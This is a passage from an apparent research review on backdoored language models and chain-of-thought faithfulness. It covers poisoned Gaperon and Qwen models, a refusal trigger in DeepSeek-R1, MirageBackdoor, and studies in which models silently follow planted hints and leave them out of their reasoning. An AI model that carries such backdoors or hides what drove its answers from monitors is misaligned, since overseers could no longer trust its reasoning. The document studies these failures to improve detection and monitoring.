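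The two accounts agree about the beginning of the process. Lasnier and colleagues found that the 8B model forms its representation of the trigger within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of its depth, or by about layer 4. This is close to where Kulumba and colleagues saw the steepest rise. In the head-by-head comparison, one head in layer 17 was important for both triggers, which may be related to the unexplained 22% effect of that layer's attention.

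The two accounts seem to conflict about the middle of the network, since one describes a signal kept apart from language and the other describes a trigger that uses language components. Much of the conflict disappears when the layers are compared, because the probes missed French most consistently in layers 17 to 26, while the three heads that stood out most clearly in both French tests are in layers 27 and 30. The trigger may follow its own route through the middle of the network and join the usual components for French near the end.

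The two studies still differ on which late components matter. Lasnier and colleagues did not patch the MLPs, so they could not have found the effect at layer 31. Kulumba and colleagues did patch the attention layers, but only layer 17 stood out, not 27 or 30. The measurements differ in several ways, including the corruption and the outcome. One study used noise and measured a set of indicator tokens, while the other used fake Latin and measured the first token of a particular French text. Also, a list of the ten strongest heads always contains ten heads, even if their effects are small, and the Jaccard index ignores effect size.

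If triggers generally act through components the model ordinarily uses near the end of the network, they are hard to remove without side effects. Disabling the components that write French would stop the trigger but could also stop the model from writing French when asked. Kulumba and colleagues noticed that corrupting the last trigger token could make the model's output nonsensical, but they didn't measure how much this harmed its normal French.

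### From a language switch to a reasoning model

The three-phase account describes one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger, which worked 98.3% of the time, because their patching results were too noisy to interpret. They think the model saw too little German for their method to work. They also did not repeat the full analysis on the smaller and larger Gaperon models. A backdoor from fine-tuning, or one that produces refusals or insecure code, might take a different route through the network.

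The language probes' failure may not be typical either, since Anthropic's probes on the sleeper agents detected triggered prompts from middle-layer activations. A probe's success probably depends on whether it is designed to detect the eventual output or the model's reaction to the trigger.

The distance between trigger and answer could matter even more in a reasoning model. In Gaperon, the last token of the trigger is also the last token of the prompt, so the signal is already at the position where the model chooses its first French word. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, "Falun Gong" was in the system prompt, and R1 wrote a whole plan before refusing. Attention heads might have attended to the name directly when R1 began its answer. Or the plan's tokens might have picked up the signal as R1 wrote them and carried it in their activations, without any sign of it in the words.

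Gaperon makes the second possibility more plausible but doesn't test it. If it is true, two identically worded plans could affect the answer differently because the model processed one of them after a trigger.

Activation patching could distinguish the two routes. Researchers would give R1 the same written plan under two prompts, one naming Falun Gong and the other naming a harmless client with a name of the same length. As R1 began its answer to the Falun Gong prompt, they would replace what its attention heads read from the name's tokens with the corresponding activations from the other run, leaving the plan's activations unchanged. If the refusal disappeared, the answer must have drawn on the name directly. If it remained, they would replace the activations of the plan's tokens instead. If the refusal disappeared only then, that would mean the plan had carried the trigger's signal to the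 answer.

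## A poisoned Qwen model: wrong reasoning, mostly unchanged answers

DeepSeek-R1 wrote sound plans and then refused to carry them out. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on data in which the reasoning for certain problems shifted to a different problem, while the questions and final answers stayed correct. The model's reasoning learned to shift too, but most of its answers still addressed the original question.

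The problem itself triggered this backdoor, however the user worded it. The main experiment used four similar-looking problems, each asking for the last three digits of a product. One multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to x, written x!, and the others multiply the first x numbers of a well-known sequence (Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne). The training data led from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and from Lucas to Mersenne numbers.

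Ordinary tests gave little sign of the change. On 500 standard mathematics problems, the most heavily poisoned model scored 89.8%, compared with 89.0% for a model fine-tuned without the poison. It solved three fewer problems on a competition set, but that set has only 30 questions.

### What the rates count

The researchers tested each model on 400 questions, 100 for each problem, using values of x that were not in the training data.

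| Poisoned share of training data | Reasoning ended on another problem | Answer addressed another problem | Answer had the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67% |
| 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66% |
| 13.0% | 58% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 15.3% | 57.5% | 13% | 66.75% |
| 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% | 68% |

Foerster and colleagues counted reasoning as diverted only if it ended on one of the other problems, so a detour that the model later abandoned did not count. The overall rate also includes the Mersenne questions, although the training data had no examples of reasoning that moved from those questions to another problem. Without them, the highest rate is 85%.

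An answer counted as diverted only if it was recognisably about a different problem. This criterion can miss some of the reasoning's influence, because the model sometimes answered the original problem with the number it had calculated for the other one.

At the largest dose, at most 22% of the cases with diverted reasoning also had a diverted answer, and reaching 22% assumes that every diverted answer followed diverted reasoning. From the 8.3% dose upwards, this share stayed between 15% and 23%. More poison diverted more of the reasoning but did not make the answer depend on it more. Results were similar on two sets of coding problems, with diverted reasoning in 41% and 36% of cases and diverted answers in 9% and 8%.

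The last column of the table needs more care, because a detour can lead to the correct number by accident. From x = 15 onwards, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in three zeros, so a model that solved the Fibonacci problem instead of the factorial one would still give the correct value. This can't happen with the other two products, which never end in a zero because no Lucas number is divisible by 5 and every Mersenne number is odd.

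The model can evidently reach the correct answer after reasoning about something else. At the largest dose, 63.75% of cases had diverted reasoning and 68% had the correct value, so at least 31.75% must have had both. Even if the model got every factorial question right by coincidence, at least 40 or so of the other 300 questions would still have had diverted reasoning and a correct value.

### Correcting the detour or ignoring it

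Foerster and colleagues suggest two reasons why it is hard to change the model's answer by changing its reasoning. The model may detect the detour and correct itself, or the answer may depend on knowledge that the written reasoning doesn't control.

Correction during the reasoning can't explain the gap between 63.75% and 14%, because the 63.75% of chains of thought counted as diverted already excludes those in which the model returned to the original problem before it finished reasoning. The model also openly disagreed with the detour in only 17 of 680 chains of thought. In one of them, it went back and forth over whether the question was about factorials or Fibonacci numbers, considered a mistranslation from Chinese, and wrongly settled on Fibonacci numbers.

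The change usually came after the reasoning. In one example, the model began with 59!, moved through the other three problems, and then started again from 59! in its answer, where it counted factors of 2 and 5. The answer was a short solution, so the model had enough room to redo the work.

Training favored this behavior because each poisoned example had a detour in its reasoning but a correct answer. A model that let the detour determine its answer would have fitted the examples badly. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning should have taught the model to ignore the detours. They suspect that the model learned to switch problems at the markers around the reasoning and the answer. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the model tended to switch problems at each one. R1's refusals also began at the boundary between reasoning and answer, although nobody knows whether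 the mechanism is similar.

The researchers describe the result as emergent robustness. That may be too general, because the robustness could come from the correct answers in the poisoned data. To find out how robust reasoning models are without this training, we need to test models that weren't trained on such data.

### Detours in models without the poison

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted reasoning about an unrelated question at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Large models recognised such passages as irrelevant almost perfectly when asked, but mostly failed to recover when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case across all the kinds of unhelpful reasoning tested,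 accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model had recovered from a short passage. In 16, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it solved the right question only in its response, and in the other 5 it was right by chance. Both explanations proposed for the poisoned Qwen therefore occur in a single model.

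von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They disturbed the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, which included wrong steps, invented facts and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Most models still answered correctly in nearly every case.

The difference probably comes from where the disturbance appeared. Von Recum and colleagues let each model begin with its own correct reasoning and usually changed only one step, so the earlier steps still addressed the right problem. Yang and colleagues put the irrelevant passage first. The nine models recovered less well when the disturbance came early. Those tests also used only problems that all the models had already solved.

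The models usually recovered after an expression of doubt such as "Wait". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning, the paraphrase kept the content but removed many of these expressions, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Accuracy then fell more consistently than after any of the planted errors. Recovery could also make the reasoning much longer. Inserting unrelated encyclopedia text more than tripled its length on average.

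The poisoned Qwen rarely expressed doubt about its detours, perhaps because it had learned to write them, so they did not stand out as an inserted passage would. Its behaviour resembles the 9 cases in which the R1 model solved the question afresh in its response, and fine-tuning may have made doing so much more common.

### Asking for an immediate answer

Researchers could test this by limiting how much new reasoning the model can do in its answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, in which researchers change the conclusion of the reasoning and compare the answers from two runs. In one run the model answers normally and can explain itself, and in the other it must give the result immediately.

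Suppose the question asks for the last three digits of 59!, which are 000, but the reasoning works out a different product and ends with 432. If the model gave 432 when answering immediately and 000 when answering normally, that would mean it relied on the reasoning's conclusion unless it had room to rework the problem. If it gave 000 both times, it would not need that room. If it gave 432 both times, its answer would depend on the reasoning in both cases.

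*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines two measures from these comparisons. Draft reliance is 1 if the normal and immediate answers agree, and 0 otherwise. Draft-answer consistency is 1 if the answer matches the altered conclusion, and 0 otherwise. Reliance alone can mislead. A model that ignored the reasoning completely and answered 000 both times would have a reliance of 1 but a consistency of 0.

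Foerster and colleagues did not report such a test. Even an immediate answer of 000 would leave some doubt, since the model might have silently corrected the reasoning or never used it. Hiding the question should help distinguish these cases, because a model that ignores its reasoning and works only from the question could no longer answer.

### Correct answers with the question hidden

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with simpler errors. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers began the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there and calculated that 10 eggs were left and that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct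 amount, $18.

The table shows how often four models gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning on grade-school problems. In one variant, the researchers hid the question, so the model had only the corrupted reasoning. In another, they ended the reasoning right after the false sum.

| Model | Question visible | Question hidden | Reasoning ended after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 20.1% | 12.1% | 80.5% |
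| R1-distilled, 8 billion | 55.1% | 41.4% | 67.3% |
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | 77.4% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 74.0% | 66.8% | 80.1% |

The small Qwen3 model has a low rate in the first column partly because it often corrected the error openly in its reasoning, which the R1 models did in fewer than 6% of cases. On new problems with different numbers and settings, the R1 models still recovered without openly correcting the error 69% to 72% of the time, so memorised answers do not explain the results.

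Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally and do not merely ignore the reasoning. The hidden-question test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the reasoning repeats the facts in the question. With the question hidden, the 32-billion-parameter model could still read that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins. It could have solved the problem again from these numbers without detecting that 6 was wrong. The test therefore shows only that the model can do without the original question. Asking for an immediate answer with the question hidden would show whether the model needed to write out the new calculation.

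The researchers also looked for an internal sign of correction. A linear probe distinguished runs that recovered from runs that did not, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on the grade-school problems. However, they averaged the activations over the final answer, and by then the model had already written either the right calculation or the wrong one. The probe might therefore have detected the result of the recovery rather than its cause.

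In a more informative experiment, they steered the models along the average difference between the activations of recovered runs and those of ordinary correct runs. In the small Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy after a planted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to just over 50%. The words most closely associated with this direction included "wrongly" and "Nope". Steering along this direction can evidently make a model check its work more or less thoroughly, but this does not establish that the unsteered models silently corrected the error before writing the answer.

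Models were much worse at repairing their own mistakes. When the reasoning on unaltered grade-school problems went wrong on its own, the answer was correct in only about 5% to 11% of cases. A model tends to make mistakes on problems it finds hard, and a second attempt will often fail in the same way. These models would hardly ever produce a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 on their own. The poisoned Qwen may have recovered so often for a similar reason, since it already knew how to work with factorials. Neither experiment suggests that the answer stage will correct reasoning that fails because the model doesn't know how to solve the problem.

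### When the evidence is an image

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) gave models a false statement that the models could check against an image. In one case, the reasoning began by claiming that a tennis player's shorts were blue, although they were black in the photograph. The researchers tested ten open models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. They analysed only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted statement and with a true one.

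The models overcame the false statement only about 50% of the time with photographs, but 86% of the time when a written description replaced the photograph. Models that adopted the false claim still kept most of their attention on the image, but they almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues then compared the answer stated in the reasoning with the final answer. Of 24,451 outputs, 2,914 explicitly settled on the false answer in the reasoning, but 742 of those still ended with the correct answer. In these cases, the model typically looked at the image again after the reasoning ended and restarted the task. The opposite change, from a correct answer in the reasoning to the false final answer, happened only 22 times. Final answers can also differ from the reasoning in text-only models, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found this for mentions of hints.

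The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. MiMo-VL-7B gave the correct final answer in 290 of the 651 cases in which its reasoning had reached the false one, while ERNIE-4.5-VL did so in only 16 of 506. A developer would therefore have to measure the strength of the link between reasoning and answer for each model.

The difference between 742 and 22 may make the answer stage look more reliable than it is. The researchers put the falsehood only in the reasoning, while the question and image both supported the correct answer, so starting again from the question and image was almost certain to help. If the prompt contained the misleading cue, starting again would bring the model back to it.

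They also ran a version of that experiment with the false statement in the user's prompt instead of the reasoning. Gemma-4-26B had been the best at resisting false statements in its own reasoning, but its recovery rate on photographs fell from 84% to 37%, while Kimi-VL-A3B's rose from 17% to 64%. How well a model resists false statements in its reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists them in a prompt.

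### Why a weak link works both ways

When an answer depends little on the written reasoning, errors in the reasoning do less harm, but correct reasoning also does less to keep the answer correct. As a rough model, suppose an answer is based on the written reasoning with probability k and otherwise comes directly from the prompt. If a trigger corrupts only the reasoning, a fraction k of the answers will be wrong. If it corrupts only the direct route, a fraction 1 − k will be wrong, and all of those wrong answers will appear after sound reasoning.

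In the most heavily poisoned Qwen, at most 22% of detours could have reached the answer. With k = 0.22, the first trigger would spoil 22% of answers and the second 78%. The second figure is only an illustration, because Foerster and colleagues did not plant a trigger that acted on the answer alone, and k need not be the same in both cases. They did see some cases where the model reached the right result in its reasoning and then gave a different answer. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can deliberately train a model to keep its reasoning clean and change only its final answer.

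The poisoned Qwen's reasoning is a useful warning that someone tampered with its training, even when the answer is correct. A monitor that read only the answers would miss most of the evidence. But odd reasoning is also common in clean data. When Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to look for inconsistencies in the training examples, it flagged 43.9% of the clean ones and, in one of the coding sets, only 63.8% of the poisoned ones.

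A more specific check compares the reasoning's conclusion with the final answer. It would catch the poisoned Qwen when its reasoning ended on Lucas numbers and its answer on factorials, and it would catch R1 when it finished a plan and then refused. It would miss cases where the answer followed the detour, because the two would agree. A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In the image experiments it was nearly always the reasoning, while in R1's refusals it was the answer. The check also needs a stated conclusion, which Lyu and colleagues found in only 34% of the chains of thought they examined. For the rest, a developer would have to find out which written steps the answer depends on, for instance by editing them one at a time.

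## Hints in test questions: does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer won't reveal a cue that changes both. Researchers who know the cue can detect its effect by asking the same question with and without it. In most studies of this kind, they write the cue themselves, as a hint toward one option in a multiple-choice question, and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint that changed its answer. Both steps rely on knowing the cue, which makes the task much easier than finding an unknown trigger.

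### The same question, asked twice

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) follows the usual procedure of asking a model each question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the case counts as influenced. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning in each influenced case acknowledges the hint. The tested model's faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

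Some answers would have changed without the hint, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each, then repeat each question with a hint naming one of the three options the model didn't choose, picked at random. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 80 of those, so the raw mention rate is 40%.

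On another 80 questions, the answer moves to one of the two options that were neither hinted at nor chosen first. The hint gave the model no reason to choose these, so answers move to each of them by chance about 40 times. About 40 answers would presumably have moved to the hinted option by chance too, which leaves 160 that moved because of the hint. If the reasoning mentioned the hint only in these 160 cases, the corrected rate is 80 out of 160, or 50%.

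This correction assumes that chance favours the options equally, as it does on average when hints are chosen at random. If the hints instead name the correct answer and the researchers keep only questions the model first got wrong, chance favours the hinted option, because a second attempt is more likely to land on the correct option than on another wrong one. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put 198 graduate-level science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If chance explained 100 of the 200 moves in the invented example, the corrected rate would be 80%, twice the raw one.

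Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a more direct control. They measure how often the model picks the hinted option without the hint, and subtract this from the share of all questions on which it follows the hint without acknowledging it. In the first version of the example, the model silently follows the hint on 120 of 1,000 questions, or 12%, and chance accounts for 4%, so the hint's unacknowledged effect is 8 percentage points.

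### Turpin and Chen

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they biased the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by adding an expert's supposed answer or arranging the worked examples so the right option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias. A later blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that this is evidence against the simple view that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

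Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did, even after adjusting for false positives.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, then tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Later work often gives their results as 25% for Claude and 39% for R1, but differs on what these figures cover. *Lie to Me* treats them as overall rates across the six types. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, also by Young, describes 25% as a rate for "some hint types". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites what appears to be the same study for a rate below 20%.

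An average across types of hint can hide very different results. METR cites Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning mentioned the hint 60% of the time when it was a professor's opinion and 0% of the time when it was grading code that revealed the answer. METR also found that such rates changed with small details of how the prompt presented the hint.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to exploit hints for reward. Young reports that the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded them for using the hints but gave them no reason to write about it.

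### What a reader of the answers misses

Young's data come from 12 open models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. For the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searches the reasoning and the answer separately for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
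|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

A reader would have found a mention of the hint in 88% of cases by reading only the reasoning, but in about a third by reading only the answers. Reading the answers as well as the reasoning would have added just 48 cases. Many people who use a model's output read only the answers, because the service hides the reasoning or because they don't have time to read thousands of words of it.

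How much someone who reads only the final answers would miss depends on the model. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 23.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 93.0%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint. In one case, the hint claimed that unauthorised access to an answer key had shown B to be correct. GPT-OSS-120B discussed this in its reasoning and then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 followed the same hint but told the reader where the answer came from.

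The prompt asked the model to select exactly one option, and a one-letter answer has no room to mention the hint. Such answers made up most of the omissions in the models with the highest rates, so the 55.4% partly reflects the answer format. A model that had to explain its choice might mention the hint more often, or it might invent an explanation.

R1 did the latter on a medical question about diabetes and urinary catheters. Its reasoning included a good argument for option B, that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, but the hint favoured D, that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. In its answer, R1 argued for D on the grounds that diabetics produce more dilute urine, a plausible argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. The answer did not mention the hint.

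All these figures are approximate because the word search can miss paraphrases and count ordinary words by accident. The search terms included "source" for hints in the question's metadata and "consistent" for hints about the model's own earlier answer. Such words are much more likely to appear by chance in long reasoning than in a short answer, which would inflate the 55.4%.

The paper also describes no correction for chance. The influenced cases came from about 35,000 replies to hinted questions. If 3% of those replies would have ended on the hinted option even without the hint, they would account for about 1,050 cases, nearly as many as the 1,236 that didn't mention the hint. The 11.8% may therefore include many cases in which the hint had no effect and the reasoning had no influence to mention.

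### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A model can mention a professor's opinion and still present its answer as the result of its own analysis. Young scored the influenced cases in two ways that treat such reasoning differently. The first method counted the reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it contained a characteristic phrase, and a panel of three language models judged only the remaining cases. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

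| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning that followed the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge classified only about half of it as relying on that opinion. A mention may be enough for a monitor that only flags reasoning for closer review. A reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs the stricter standard. By that standard, models least often acknowledged relying on the two hints that apply social pressure.

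The scoring method can matter as much as the model. Under the stricter judge, R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the hosted model explain the gap. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may matter too. In work by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may mention a hint mainly because it conflicts with the model's own reasoning, in which case tests with wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge hints in general.

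Another weakness of these rates is that they cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%, even though its explanations would not show which hints mattered. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came close to producing such a model when they trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour. They gave it questions that included the user's opinion, then asked why it had answered as it did. It credited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where the opinion only agreed with what it would have answered anyway. Before the training, both rates were 1%.

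*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the opposite objection, that reasoning that omits the hint may only be incomplete. In the small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. But in many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning did affect some of them.

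They also sampled 128 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies that followed the hint would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion and k was 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in the metadata, the chance hardly rose with k. The chance can be near 90% even when most replies don't mention the hint. If each reply has a 13% chance of mentioning it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will. Repeated sampling can therefore help a developer find out what influences a model, but someone who reads a single reply will usually see no mention of the hint.

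### Hints that take work to use

METR argued that researchers should worry less when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, and ask instead whether the reasoning reveals enough to show what the model is doing. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But if the hint gives the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002, the reasoning should show steps, because the calculation is too long for a single pass.

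To test this, METR replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen3 model could work out each one without reasoning. If a model succeeded at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring reasoning.

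The model used such clues in 21,272 replies, and METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because showing the steps is enough to meet it. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to write like a caveman who feels answers from the trees and stars. The model worked out that the remainder of 56,892 divided by 100 is 92, then wrote that it had counted 92 stars. Its account of where the answer came from was false, but a reader could still follow the arithmetic. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with difficult clues.

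METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and the model's reasoning, but not the prompt or the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the uses and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It still detected about 99% of the uses when the clue needed no reasoning.

The choice of problems probably explains much of the last result, in which the difficulty of the clue seemed not to matter. A model that can't solve a problem but still gives the right four-digit number has to jump to it at some point, and the jump is easy to spot. With only four options, a model can write a plausible argument for any of them, as R1 did for the catheters. METR points out that the clue cases and the honest cases used different prompts, which could have made them easier to tell apart. It had to press the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored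 many of them more than 85% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on multiple-choice questions. They were trying to reproduce a result that Emmons and colleagues had found in Google's Gemini models in 2025. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata. A complex hint gave the wrong answer as a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

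With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's excess fell to 5 points, and most models were close to zero. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although it received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always showed the calculation. Each model answered only 60 questions, so 5 points is about three questions.

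This supports METR's central claim, with a qualification that Dhoot and colleagues make themselves. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't do the calculation silently, or because having to write the calculation out makes it less likely to use a suspicious hint. In the second case, the model might be able to leave the calculation out of its written reasoning if it had a reason to.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate without it. A hint that one model has to work through in writing may be simple for a newer one, so a developer can't assume that older results still hold.

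Dhoot and colleagues, however, tried five kinds of complex hint and found no correlation between how much each model needed its reasoning and how often it followed the hint without mentioning it. Models often worked through hints in writing even when they didn't need to. This is good for monitoring at present, but it means that some of the openness comes from habit, which further training could change.

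Results from OLMo-3, a model whose developers published its intermediate training stages, show such a change. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed simple hints on 19% of questions and did not acknowledge the hint in 43% of those cases, with a correction for chance. It often said that it was following the hint, writing in one case that it would go with B because of the metadata, "but I'm not sure why". The next stage trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. It then followed hints on 15% of questions, but did not acknowledge them in 57% of those cases, and tended to construct an argument that led to the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered the rate of following hints to 10% without significantly changing how often the model left them unacknowledged. Hints therefore misled the final model less often than the fine-tuned one, but the remaining cases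 were more difficult to spot.

METR's argument therefore applies much more to some behaviours with hidden triggers than to others. METR expects planning and sabotage to show up in the reasoning, but accepts that sycophantic answers, or subtly different behaviour during a test, may not. The reasoning may also leave out a name that triggers a refusal. When a model does mention its trigger, as Qwen3-32B did with Singapore, this helps an observer, but the model didn't have to write it.

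A model's activations might show that it used a hint when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before a model begins its reasoning can predict whether it will use a hint, and do so as well as a language model that reads all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning do better. Hint use may be largely determined before the model writes anything, or the early probes may just detect questions that are hard for the model, where a hint easily changes its answer.

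### Predicting the answer to an altered question

A stated reason can also be tested by what it implies. If a model diagnoses heart disease and says that the patient's age was decisive, a much younger patient with the same symptoms should get a different diagnosis. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and asked it to predict the first model's new answer. The predictor did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is

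gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 points still available, a gain of 30%. The gain is 0 if the explanation doesn't help and negative if it misleads the predictor.

Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was similar with the chain of thought in place of an explanation written for the user. The stated reasons therefore contained information about how the models decide, but most of the predictors' errors remained.

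Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and nothing in the first answer suggested that sex had affected the choice.

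Unlike the paired-prompt test, this method doesn't require the model to mention any particular cue, and it penalises an explanation that attributes the answer to everything. But like any test, it can't reveal a trigger that doesn't appear in its questions. Mayne and colleagues altered at most two features of each case, using other cases from the same public datasets.

Karvonen and colleagues studied less orderly behaviour, with less encouraging results. They had an AI agent search replies to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for anything unexpected. The agent made various edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred. The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain such behaviour, but the explanations didn't help any of five predictors. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the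 new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision about a short list of facts, any of which the model could easily name. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was surprising, so neither the model nor an observer was likely to think of its causes.

In one example, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two for a story. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When an agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so its position must have affected the choice far more than the stated reason did.

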